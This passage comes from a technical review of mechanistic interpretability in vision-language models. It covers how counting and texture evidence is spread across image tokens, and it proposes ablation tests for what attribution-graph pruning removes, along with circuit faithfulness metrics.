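*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) makes the objection more specific to texture. It trained sparse autoencoders on register tokens and on high-norm patch tokens (outliers), then used Gemma 3 to describe the patches that most activated each feature. The descriptions were mostly about objects and other high-level content for register tokens, and mostly about background and texture for outliers. The paper suggests that outliers act as a "texture sink". However, outliers tend to occur in background patches, so descriptions of those patches would mention background and texture whatever the tokens stored.

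Tests inside vision-language models have led to different conclusions about how important these tokens are. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues that high-attention tokens passed from the image encoder to the language model are crucial. *SinkPruner* (2026) treats high-norm tokens as redundant and removes them, partly because they are concentrated in repetitive background areas. Repetitive areas are also likely to contain texture, so their tokens could still matter for naming a fabric even if they are unnecessary for naming an object.

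Ablation provides more direct evidence. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces groups of image tokens with an average token in three models. The results indicate that the information needed to name and locate an object lies within its boundaries. *CircuitProbe* (2025) reports a similar pattern for video. In one model, replacing 573 object tokens lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by 92.6%, while replacing 900 random tokens lowered it by 10.7%.

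*GeoLLaVA-8K* (2025) reports that in a model for satellite and aerial images, ablating an average of 3.6 high-norm tokens turned 18.1% of initially correct object identifications into errors on one measure and 9.7% on another. Some of the evidence was therefore in a handful of tokens, but without them the model still identified most of those objects correctly.

These ablations all concern objects, for which the object's own tokens should matter most. They provide much less evidence about questions such as "Is this indoors?" or "What is this fabric?", where a summary of the whole picture would be more useful. Choosing which tokens to ablate by their norm may also miss that summary. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that, in image generators with registers, the registers with the highest norms contained almost no information about the image's class, while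 some with moderate norms predicted it with about 90% accuracy. If the same is true of the encoders in vision-language models, ablating the highest-norm tokens could have little effect even if a few other tokens hold most of the evidence about the scene.

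## Counting: interventions on image tokens

Counting is a stricter test of pruning than naming a fabric, because the answer is the size of the sum. A graph that loses a quarter of the evidence for denim still supports the answer "denim." Suppose a model correctly counts twelve apples, and each apple contributes 1 to a total of 12, or 8.3%. The standard rule keeps nodes up to 80% of the total. Nine apples make up 75% and ten make up 83%, so the rule keeps nine. The pruned graph then has "twelve" as its output but includes the evidence for only nine apples.

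A share of 8.3% also understates how much each apple matters. To answer "twelve", a model needs something that responds to twelve apples but not to eleven, such as a feature with a bias of −11:

h = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₂ − 11

Each x is 1 if that apple is present. With all twelve apples, h is 1 and the feature is active. If any one is missing, h is 0 and the feature is off. The feature therefore depends on all twelve edges, although each is small, and the nine left after pruning would give an h of −2.

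This example assumes that the model adds up evidence over positions. The model could instead recognise the number early, much as people see three dots without counting them, and store it in one strong feature that pruning would keep. Hiding one object's tokens after the image encoder has finished can help show which mechanism the model uses. The model's count should fall by one if it adds up evidence over positions, but stay the same if the number is already stored in other tokens.

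### Hiding objects one at a time

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a small model they trained from scratch, with two layers in the image encoder and two in the language model. The model counted black stones among a varying number of white ones on a Go board with 361 points, each matching one image token. It counted perfectly up to 49, the largest number of stones in its training images.

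The researchers then masked the tokens of k black stones so that attention could not read them. When they masked up to three stones, the answer fell by exactly k in nearly every case. Accuracy fell slightly at four stones and further at five, to either 77.2% or 73.25% (the paper gives both figures). Pang and colleagues suggest that masking so many tokens changes how attention is distributed.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the model infers the count from the fraction of tokens that are black, as it could with a head that attends evenly. After k of the N black stones disappear, it would estimate the number left as

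(N − k) × 361 / (361 − k)

For k = 5, the formula's result rounds to the wrong number whenever N is 41 or more. If all counts from 5 to 49 were equally common, accuracy would be 80%. The formula gives 98% for k = 4 and no errors for smaller k. The match is close, but it doesn't prove that the model attends evenly.

Masking three stones lowered the answer by three, which is the clearest evidence that the model counts by summing over positions. If the encoder had already stored the total elsewhere, the answer would not have dropped by three. But a two-layer encoder has little opportunity to collect a total, so larger encoders may behave differently.

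Pang and colleagues also studied Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model from Alibaba, using boards with up to 20 black stones. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate whether each image token contained a black stone. The sum of these estimates was within 0.1 of the true count on average, even when the model answered wrongly. The evidence was therefore available in the individual image tokens, but the researchers added up the estimates themselves, so this does not show that the model combines the evidence in the same way.

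In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to an earlier study that relied on probes. They argue that on images this simple, a probe can count with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything.

Some text models also appear to collect a count over positions. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes shifting the part of the activations that represents the count at every item in a list. From the middle layers onwards, this moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per item in three of six models. Random shifts of the same size, and shifts at the answer position alone, moved it little. The answer did not move in the other three models, so the mechanism varies even in text.

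A model could also keep a running count, with "one" stored at the first object, "two" at the second and the total at the last. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that individual tokens or visual features hold positional count information of this kind, which researchers can extract and transfer to another context. A running count would survive pruning better than a plain sum, because the strongest edge could come from one token that holds the total.

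### Swapping image tokens between pictures

Che and colleagues looked for the count inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. They made 100 pairs of pictures of black dots on a white canvas. The two pictures in a pair had the same layout but different numbers of dots, for example three and five. Each canvas was 336 pixels wide, and each dot sat at the centre of its own 28-pixel cell. The model builds an image token from four neighbouring patches, so each cell corresponds to one token and each picture to 144 tokens.

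They first ran the model on the picture with the altered count and recorded its hidden states. They then ran it on the other picture, replaced the hidden states of one of six groups of tokens at one layer with the recorded ones, and checked whether the answer changed to the altered count. This method is called activation patching, and the overwrite rate is the share of answers that change. The six groups were the system prompt, all image tokens, the user's question, the generated tokens, the last image token and the last token of the prompt.

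Before layer 15, patching all the image tokens had a strong and steady effect. From layer 15 the effect fell sharply, while the effect of patching the last prompt token rose to a peak at layer 23. Patching the question or the system prompt made almost no difference. Che and colleagues plot the overwrite rates without stating exact values. They conclude that layers 15 to 22 transfer the count from the image to the position where the model answers.

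The hidden state at that position changed over similar layers. When the researchers converted it directly into predicted words, the correct number entered the top ten between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first by layers 27 and 28. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same transfer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which counted only 24% of the dot pictures correctly, the image tokens also lost influence, but the last prompt token did not take it over.

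Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) ran an independent check in *Getting to the Point*, using 5,184 pairs of pictures showing one to nine objects. They fine-tuned models to count, then patched all the image tokens at each layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching stopped changing the answer at around layers 18 to 22. In models trained to give the number directly, the transition was more gradual and varied with the count, so they suggest that larger counts may take more layers.

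They also trained models to write the coordinates of every object before giving the count. These models based the count mostly on the written coordinates and largely ignored the picture. An attribution graph for the final number would therefore start mainly from text, but pruning could still remove much of the evidence, because it can be spread as evenly across twelve pairs of coordinates as across twelve objects.

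The depth of the transfer varies by task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that information moved from image tokens to text tokens in the middle layers on some tasks, but that for object recognition, patching the image tokens had an effect throughout the network. The layers that matter for counting dots may therefore be the wrong ones to search for evidence about a fabric.

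### Patching only the objects

The experiments that patched all 144 image tokens do not show how many of those tokens hold the count. The answer would change whether each dot contributed a little or one token held the whole number. Che and colleagues do not report a test that patched only the dots. For a pair of images with three and five dots, a useful test would patch only the two cells that gained a dot. If the model adds up separate dots, patching those two tokens should raise the answer from three to five.

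Patching the last image token alone only partly tested for a running count, because the count could be stored in the image tokens for the last dot instead. Che and colleagues attribute the early influence to the image tokens as a whole, which is some evidence against a total stored mainly in the last image token.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) has the same gap on a different task, in which the pictured object has an unexpected colour, such as a blue banana. Patching the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers in nine models. Patching the image tokens preserved 97% to 101% of the effect of patching all tokens in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, and 70% in Qwen2-VL. The paper says last-token patching failed because visual information is spread over many image tokens, but its comparison shows only that the information was in the image tokens, not how it was divided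 among them.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patched individual objects, though in an image classifier without a language model. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count from one to ten, which it did without error. The pictures contained squares covering one patch and rectangles covering three, and every patch was either completely filled or empty. The model produced its output from a summary token, as CLIP's image encoder does.

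In one pair of pictures, the first contained objects A and B and the second contained only A. Copying B's activations from the first run into the second changed the answer from one to two, as expected if the model sums over separate objects, but this worked only in the early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's activations had the same effect even though A was in both pictures, so by then A's token carried some information about the rest of the picture.

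That information was incomplete. When Huang and Chang tested pictures with three or four objects, patching some of the objects often restored only part of the count (layers start from 0):

| Full picture | Objects left in the altered picture | Objects patched | Highest count restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 objects | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2, at layers 7–8 |
| 3 objects | Rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 2 |
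| 3 objects | Two squares | Both squares | 3, at layers 6–9 |
| 4 objects | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2, at layers 6–8 |
| 4 objects | Rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 3, at layers 6–7 |
| 4 objects | Rectangle | Rectangle and any two squares | Less than 4 |

In the middle layers, each object token seems to carry its own object's presence and a rough trace of the others. If each token represented only its own object, patching the rectangle would have changed nothing, because the rectangle was already there. Patching it did have an effect, but was not enough, as it would have been if every token held the complete number. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs, all from one model trained on one artificial task.

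Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total from single tokens. Probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate only in the final layers, where patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the summary token passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing new information into the summary token in the middle layers, which would undo an earlier patch.

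These results make the labels in an attribution graph harder to interpret. A feature that is active on pictures of four objects may encode the number four without affecting the answer. An object token can also affect the count before anyone can read a number from it, so a reader who keeps only features with clear number labels may discard the part of the graph that produces the count.

### Where contributions are small and where they are strong

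Che and colleagues patched single attention heads as well. They scored each by how much patching it changed the difference between the logits of the two possible answers. Of the model's 784 heads, 43 scored above 0.05. The table shows six of them, with the share of their attention that went to the image, the part of that share that fell on regions with objects, and how often the top word decoded from the head's output was the correct count:

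| Layer and head | Importance | Attention to image | Part on objects | Correct count decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, head 1 | 0.393 | 90.3% | 26.0% | 0% |
| 18, head 10 | 0.521 | 93.7% | 12.9% | 3% |
| 19, head 17 | 0.098 | 94.2% | 48.1% | 5% |
| 26, head 24 | 0.792 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 53% |
| 26, head 25 | 0.716 | 31.4% | 2.3% | 77% |
| 26, head 26 | 0.801 | 3.4% | 3.2% | 55% |

The heads in layers 16 to 19 attend mainly to the image but seldom produce a recognisable number. Those in layer 26 have the highest importance scores and often produce the number, but attend much less to the image. The decoding method detects only words, so it could miss a number that the earlier heads pass on in another form. Still, the pattern fits a model that collects evidence first and turns it into a number later.

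Head 10 in layer 18 puts about 12% of its attention on objects, or an average of 1.2% per dot when there are ten. Most of its attention goes to the rest of the canvas, perhaps because empty cells also carry information about the count, or because they attract attention without contributing much. Patching the dots and the empty cells separately would help distinguish these explanations.

After the transfer, the evidence is fairly clearly concentrated, since patching one token can change the answer and three heads in layer 26 have the largest effects. Before the transfer, larger counts more likely depend on small contributions from many image tokens, but the direct evidence for this comes from the small Go-board model and, in part, from Huang and Chang's classifier. A pruned graph of Qwen2.5-VL-7B would therefore tend to keep number features at the answer position and lose many of the edges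 that supplied them in layers 15 to 22. If those edges all came from a single "dot" feature, pooling before pruning could keep them as one strong source.

Small counts may need less protection from pruning. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B's last layer, the activations for zero to four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers overlapped. Yang and colleagues also found features in Gemma that respond to objects in groups of three. A graph can represent a count of three through one such feature, without an edge for every object.

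When the count is large, the model may also miscount. Che and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B gave the exact number for 35% of pictures with 11 to 20 dots, although it was within one for 80%. If a graph shows nine of twelve apples, pruning may have removed the other three, or the model may have missed them. The model's answer is a useful first check. If it answered "twelve", the nine apples cannot be the whole explanation, but an answer of "nine" is consistent with either possibility.

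### The hand with six fingers

Yang and colleagues showed Gemma a picture of a six-fingered hand with the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", and it wrongly answered "5". The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits such as 1 and 7. In the attribution graph, a path led from the image embeddings through features associated with five to the output. A visual feature for a hand appeared to activate the number five directly, with no sign that the model had counted the fingers.

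The graph had no feature for six, but it had features for two in the upper layers, which Yang and colleagues suspect were active because hands come in pairs. They suspect the image encoder caused the missing feature, because they had found features for groups of three in other traces. They say the model may also have ignored the sixth finger.

There are three possible explanations for the missing feature. They make different predictions if a researcher compares the picture with an edited copy in which one finger is gone:

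| Explanation | Active features before pruning | Transcoder error on the hand | What could reveal evidence for six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent six fingers | None distinguishes the two pictures by number | No consistent difference related to number | Nothing, because there is none to find |
| The evidence is in transcoder error | None distinguishes them clearly | A consistent difference related to number | A better transcoder |
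| Pruning removed the evidence | One or more distinguish them | May show no difference | A larger node limit, or pooling before pruning |

The transcoder's sparsity makes the last two harder to tell apart. Only the 48 strongest features at each position and layer stay active, so a feature for six that ranked 49th would have an activation of zero, and its contribution would become part of the transcoder error. A larger graph would not recover that contribution, even though the transcoder had learned the feature.

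Pruning is a plausible explanation here, even apart from the number of image tokens, because the influence score depends on the probability of each candidate output. A feature that supports only "6" would score low if the model gave "6" a very low probability, however active the feature was. Tracing the difference between the logits for "6" and "5" would be a better way to look for it, much as Tan and colleagues do with a wrong token and a right one.

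Searching for one feature labelled "six" could also miss evidence that is spread across the fingers. If each finger contributed separately, the evidence for six would be the sum of six contributions, and nothing on the image tokens would need to represent the number. The right test would then be whether the extra finger adds anything to the hand's combined contribution.

Pruning can explain why the graph has no feature for six, but not why the model answered five, because pruning happens afterwards. The low logit for "6" shows that any evidence for six had little effect on the output. The path from "hand" to "five" may therefore be a good explanation of the answer, with a few strong features instead of many small contributions. It is less certain whether the encoder missed the sixth finger. Pang and colleagues found that the correct count was often still available in the image tokens of a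 model that miscounted, though that model was counting separate stones on a board, which are easier to tell apart than the fingers of one hand. Ablating the features left out of the graph could show whether any of them had pushed the answer towards six.

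## How to ablate the pruned residual and read the result

The six-fingered hand and the denim photograph leave the same question open, which is whether the features missing from the graph affected the answer. A researcher can test this by switching all of them off in one run and measuring how far the answer moves. For the denim photograph, a convenient measure is the logit difference

D = logit("denim") − logit("corduroy")

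The effect of an ablation is how much it lowers D, so a positive effect means the missing features supported "denim". For the hand, D would be the logit for "5" minus the logit for "6". If the missing features had pushed the model towards "6", removing them would raise D and the effect would be negative.

A brief search found no published experiment that jointly ablates the image part of a pruned residual. The experiment below combines methods that researchers have used on features that survive pruning. Its worked examples are invented.

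### What existing tests leave out

Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time on 20 prompts and found relatively few pairs in which the source had little influence on the target but ablating the source had a large effect on it. This is good evidence that features with low influence seldom matter individually, but it doesn't cover features that matter only when their effects are added together.

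In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues perturb several features at once, choosing the groups from the graph. They mainly check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and they usually report the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They call this validation very coarse, and it tests what the graph shows rather than what pruning removed.

Mazur and colleagues took the 30 features in each graph that had the most influence on other features, ablated each one at a single position, and measured the change in the other 29, which gives 870 pairs per graph. This test would remove a rib feature active on 200 patches from only one of them. Among pairs with low or moderate predicted influence, those with similar predictions could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more, so the graph is a less reliable guide to weak contributions than to strong ones.

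Raising the graph-building budget from 500 to 1,500 backward passes improved the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects only from 0.658 to 0.691, on 30 targets. This is weak evidence that a small budget loses little, because the correlation covers only the top 30 features and could barely reflect any distributed evidence that the larger budget recovered.

Some work on making models faster removes weak items together. *Evading Visual Aphasia* (2026) examines FastV, which discards the image tokens that receive the least attention in an early layer. When FastV kept 128 of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's 576 image tokens, performance fell by 8.43%. On average, about 60 of the discarded tokens would later have ranked among the 128 most attended. Tokens that look weak in one layer can therefore matter a good deal together. But discarding a token also removes any strong features on it, so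 the result doesn't show what a pruned graph would lose.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the photograph and the question. Record D, the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, all active features and the transcoder errors.
2. Build and prune the graph, then save the kept and removed features as two lists. The removed list must include features that a node limit kept out of the graph.
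3. Split the removed list into features at image positions and features at text positions.
4. Set all the removed image features to zero in one run and record the effect on D. Restore them, do the same with the removed text features, and then with the kept features.
5. Ablate the removed image features one at a time and add up the effects.
6. Add up the signed contributions of the removed image features to get the effect that the graph predicts.

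Removing the kept features gives a drop in D to compare with the drop from removing the residual. If removing the kept features lowers D by 0.9 and removing the image residual lowers it by 1.6, the readable graph contains less of the support for "denim" than the image residual does. The text part of the residual is harder to interpret because a feature at a text position can carry visual evidence. By the later layers, attention may have copied information about the weave to the last word of the question, where the split would count it as text. A second run with an unrelated photograph would show which of these text features depend on the picture.

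Step 5 takes the most compute. An image in Gemma can have over 400,000 active features, and ablating them individually takes one run per feature. A researcher could test a random sample and scale up the result, or remove all the pruned features on one image token at a time, which takes at most 256 runs. The second option better fits the question about spatial distribution, but it can't detect redundancy between features on the same token.

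Ameisen and colleagues mostly use constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at values computed beforehand. To hold features at zero in all 34 layers, that range would have to cover nearly the whole model. With attention frozen as well, nothing could respond to the ablation, and the result would match the prediction by construction.

Subtracting each removed feature's original vector during an ordinary run has a different fault. If a feature in layer 8 depended on one in layer 5 that the run has already removed, it is weaker than before, and subtracting its full original vector removes part of the signal twice. The run should instead recompute the features in every layer before setting the removed ones to zero:

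y′ = TC*(x′) + e(x)

Here y′ is the new MLP output, x′ is the MLP's input in the altered run, TC* is the transcoder with the removed features held at zero, and e(x) is the transcoder error from the original run. Both kept features and previously inactive features can then respond. Ameisen and colleagues call a similar method iterative patching and warn that its errors can cascade because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features.

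The transcoders may also respond to a change differently from the MLPs they replace. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in a model and in its local replacement, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. Mazur and colleagues ran their ablations in the original model, reasoning that the replacement agrees with the graph by definition. The joint ablation should also be repeated in the original model, by subtracting the removed features' current vectors from its MLP outputs. If the effects in the original model and the replacement are very different, those in the original are better evidence about the model.

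This procedure removes nodes. Pruning also deletes edges between kept nodes, and testing such an edge would require subtracting the source's contribution from one target without changing its contributions to other targets.

### Comparing predicted, single and joint effects

The prediction in step 6 should sum only the paths that run from a removed feature to the output without passing through another removed feature. If a removed feature acts on D through a second one, the second feature's contribution already includes that influence, and adding the path separately would count it twice.

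Suppose pruning removed one feature from each of 160 image positions, and each feature contributes 0.01 to D in absolute size. The absolute total is then 1.6 in all three of these cases:

| Case | Signed prediction | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Distributed evidence |
| B | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Redundancy or interaction |
| C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Cancellation or noise |

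In case A, each position contributes a small effect, these effects add up, and the graph predicts their total well. A graph pruned for readability omits real support for the answer if it leaves these features out, even though no single feature contributes enough to justify keeping it.

In case B, the model compensates when one feature is missing. Attention might shift to the remaining ribs, or a previously inactive feature might take over, but neither can help once all the ribs are gone. The pruned graph therefore still leaves out evidence that the answer depends on, even though not every position was necessary.

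Interactions can also involve features with different roles. In an image generator, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. Reversing its effect produced no cats in 36 images prompted with a dog, and suppressing the dog features produced one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. The joint test used different intervention strengths, so it doesn't completely isolate the interaction, but its result would have been hard to predict from the separate tests.

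Rounding can make case A look like case B. Yang and colleagues ran their attributions in bfloat16, a compact number format. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. If the model rounds its logits this way, an effect of 0.01 will usually disappear, while a joint effect of 1.6 remains visible. The single ablations therefore need a more precise format, such as 32-bit numbers.

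Case C could mean that the positive and negative contributions cancel, or that neither set affects D much. Ablating only the positive contributions and then only the negative ones would help distinguish these explanations. Effects of about 0.8 and −0.8 would mean that the features matter but cancel, while two effects near zero would mean that the contributions made little causal difference. If they do cancel, the cancellation may still be accidental, since 160 contributions of 0.01 with random signs typically have a sum of about 0.13 in magnitude. Repeating the test on other photographs of denim would help distinguish accidental cancellation from a systematic conflict, which should involve the same features each time.

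The single effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. Suppose a feature in layer 5 supports "denim" only by activating a near-copy in layer 6. Removing either one has an effect of 0.5, and so does removing both. The single effects sum to 1.0 because they count the same signal twice. This double counting is a real risk with the near-duplicate features that Yang and colleagues often saw.

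### Number and location of positions

A curve gives more information than a single joint effect. The researcher removes the pruned features from 10 image positions, then 20, 40, 80 and all 160, and plots the effect on D. The order of positions should be random, with several repeats, since starting with the strongest positions would bend the curve.

In case A, removing half the positions should produce about half the effect, or 0.8. In case B, the curve would stay low until near the end, then rise steeply. An early rise followed by a plateau would suggest that a few positions hold most of the evidence, or that a later feature has switched off. In the woven-fabric example, a feature that needs an input above 4.0 would switch off after 200 of the 256 image tokens were removed. Removing the last 56 would have no further effect through that feature.

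The effect can also be measured separately for each region. Suppose another photograph shows a denim jacket against a wall, and the removed features occupy 80 positions on each. An effect of 1.5 from the jacket and 0.1 from the wall would indicate that the evidence lies mainly on the jacket. Equal effects would be harder to explain, because tokens on the wall may already contain information about the jacket, or the ablation may be damaging the model in general. The regions need similar numbers of removed features; otherwise, each region's effect should be divided by the number removed there.

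### Replacement values

Zero is a natural replacement for a single sparse feature, which is inactive on most inputs anyway. It is less natural for a whole image residual, because the model has never processed an image with so few active features. If only the features in a typical pruned graph by Yang and colleagues remained, fewer than one in four of Gemma's 8,704 combinations of layer and image position would keep a feature, while each has up to 48 in the intact run.

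Replacing activations with their averages avoids some of this emptiness. But if the researcher averages a rib feature over all positions in the same close-up of denim, the replacement is almost identical to the original and the ablation removes almost nothing. The average has to come from other images, preferably a varied set with little denim. Even then, it adds faint traces of many scenes to every position.

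Activations from another photograph are more realistic as a set. A swap from denim to corduroy, like the one from Mars to Earth by Yang and colleagues, would remove evidence for the first answer and add evidence for the second. If the denim residual contributes 1.6 to D and the corduroy residual −1.6, the swap lowers D by 3.2, but not all of that drop is evidence lost from the denim graph. The swap would also leave in place any evidence the two photographs share, such as evidence that the object is cloth.

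Many features that are active on denim will be inactive on corduroy, so copying the corduroy values for only the removed features comes close to setting those features to zero. A full swap also has to activate the features that are active only on corduroy.

Images have no neutral replacement patch comparable to swapping one first name for another in a text prompt. A grey square looks like a smooth surface, a blurred one looks out of focus, and random noise adds texture. Even the colour of a plain background can matter. In tests by Chandhok and colleagues, InstructBLIP recognised more objects on black than on white. The best safeguard is to run the ablation with zeros, averages and another image, and to rely most on a conclusion that all three support. Ameisen and colleagues also note earlier findings that small changes in the ablation method can greatly change scores for how well a circuit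 explains a model.

### Frozen and live attention

The joint ablation should first keep the attention patterns and normalisation denominators frozen, as they are in the graph, because only this version tests the prediction under the same conditions. This test is fairly easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues point out that freezing attention nearly forces the direct effect of one feature on another to match the graph, so the informative effects are those further along the path.

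The next run should let the model recompute its attention. Suppose a feature on the jacket's seam contributes nothing directly to "denim" but makes the question token attend to the cloth. Even the full graph omits this effect, so the pruned residual's predicted contribution omits it too. The effect can appear only in a run where attention is recomputed.

Ameisen and colleagues describe such a case in a text task. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with three options. The graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", which does not explain how the model chose 1945. Interventions showed that three features for correct answers, active on that option, were crucial. The researchers suspect that these features work by attracting attention.

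If the joint effect is 1.6 with frozen attention and 2.3 with live attention, the removed features probably also helped direct attention to the evidence. If the effect is only 0.4 with live attention, the model has compensated by attending elsewhere. The pruned features still contributed 1.6 in the original run, but the answer depended on them less than that. Normalisation can also change the result, so it's best to unfreeze it in a separate run.

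### Transcoder error

The transcoder error stays at its recorded values during these runs, so the measured effect comes only from what pruning removed. A further run can keep every feature and set the errors at image positions to zero.

If removing the image residual has an effect of 0.1 and removing the errors has an effect of 1.6, a larger graph would recover little, and the researcher needs better transcoders. If both effects are large, the residual and the errors may each hold part of the same evidence. Removing them together will then show whether one was compensating for the other.

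A weak result from zeroing the features doesn't prove that the image was unimportant. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed meaningfully. They suspect that features capture the model's mechanisms incompletely, which would leave part of the signal in place when a feature is set to zero. But negative values are a poor choice for measuring the residual, because they add opposition as well as removing support. Reversing a contribution of 1.6, for example, has a predicted effect of 3.2.

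### Controls for general damage

Removing thousands of features may disrupt the model regardless of what those features represent. D could then fall from 3.0 to 1.4 only because the model has become less certain about everything. A rough check is to ask the ablated model an unrelated question about the same photograph, such as the colour of the wall, and see whether it is less certain about that too.

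One control removes an equal number of pruned text features. A short question has far fewer active features than an image, so the researcher usually has to use only a subset of the pruned image features, for example by randomly sampling 5,000 pruned features each from the image and the text. The comparison is fairer if the two samples also change the residual stream by similar amounts, since one strong feature can alter it more than a hundred weak ones.

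Another control removes the same feature vectors at shuffled image positions. For a count, shuffling should disrupt the link between the features and the objects, so a similar effect after shuffling would suggest general damage. This control is much less useful for an even texture. If the rib feature is equally active at every position, shuffling changes almost nothing, so distributed evidence and general damage predict the same result.

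A random perturbation of equal size is more useful for texture. At each layer and position, the researcher adds a random vector of the same length as the one the ablation removed. This can be too gentle, because in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional residual stream, a random vector's component along any particular direction is typically only about 2% of its length. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that random directions may fall in dimensions the model hardly uses. A stricter test uses the directions of real features unrelated to fabric.

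The colour experiment by Mazur and colleagues shows that changing the same number of features can do very different amounts of damage, so matching the number is not enough. Each four-feature intervention changed the red feature and three others, always at the same strength. The intervention destroyed the object in 0.4% of images when the researchers chose the other three features by their activity on the prompt, and in 75.8% when they chose them by contrast with a neutral prompt. These interventions were, however, far stronger than setting features to zero.

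The researcher should therefore repeat the random control many times and compare the joint effect with the full range of control results. If 50 control runs change D by anything from a rise of 0.3 to a drop of 0.4, a joint drop of 1.6 is probably specific to the removed image features. If the control runs lower D by 1.4 on average, most of the joint drop could be due to general damage from the ablation.

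## What residual tests on language-model circuits have found

Researchers have run joint ablations on text models for years. They usually begin with a circuit, a small part of a model that they believe performs a particular task. Then they either ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still answers correctly, or ablate the circuit itself and check whether the model fails. The part outside the circuit corresponds to the pruned residual, so these experiments are the closest evidence on how much that residual can matter.

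### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

Wang and colleagues published an influential example in 2022. They identified a circuit by hand in GPT-2 small for the task that Chen and colleagues later borrowed, completing a sentence about two people with the recipient's name. To test it, they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages from similar sentences that used three different names. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained:

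share recovered = D(circuit) / D(full model)

where D is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. The circuit recovered 87%.

That seems to leave 13% for the rest of the model, but the figure depends on the choice of ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test on the same circuit with small changes:

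| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Apply the ablation at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations put the circuit above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges at specific positions, which most closely matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, gave a median well above 100%. At that level, the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, which suggests that the ablated parts worked against that name on balance. At 87%, they appear to have supported it, so even the sign of a residual's effect can depend on the method.

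Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Averaging an image residual's effects could hide the same problem. If the residual adds 1.6 to the lead of "denim" in one photograph and subtracts 1.6 in another, its average effect across the two is zero.

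Part of the difficulty is that different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". The model uses one of its connections only for information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys information the model needs, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test. It does not count when the test instead copies the connection's value from another input, because the value is the same.

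*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that harms the model least. This produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. If an image residual still had a large effect under this replacement, it would be harder to attribute the effect to an unnatural input. But computing the constant, like computing an average, would require many images.

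Miller and colleagues tested circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. The sparse-feature circuits that Marks and colleagues studied in 2024 are more like attribution graphs, and the scores of these circuits may be either more or less sensitive to the method than those Miller and colleagues tested.

### Ablating the circuit itself

A circuit can pass the first kind of test and still be incomplete. If a model has two paths that can each produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them will still produce it. Wang and colleagues proposed a second test, in which researchers remove the same components from both the circuit and the full model. The two should still behave alike if the circuit is complete, but a circuit that lacks the backup path may fail when the model still produces the answer.

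This test is useful for finding backups but adds little when evidence is distributed. If pruning deletes all 256 image edges in the woven-fabric example, the target's input is already 2.56 lower than in the full model. Removing the same strong edges from the pruned graph and the full model leaves that gap unchanged.

The results also vary with the components removed. Chen and colleagues found that five random choices gave one method's circuits an average score of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6. They prefer to ablate the whole circuit and see how well the rest of the model performs. These are GPT-2 small's accuracies on the recipient task after they removed circuits of two sizes:

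| Search method | Standard search, 100 edges | Standard search, 5,000 edges | Two-way search, 100 edges | Two-way search, 5,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (tests edges in turn) | 73% | 26% | 63% | 21% |
| EAP (estimates effects from gradients) | 74% | 29% | 51% | 9% |
| Edge Pruning (learns which edges to keep) | 76% | 21% | 66% | 11% |

The standard search corrupts edges in a normal run and checks whether the output gets worse. The two-way search also restores edges in a corrupted run, which can reveal backups because restoring any one of them can recover the answer.

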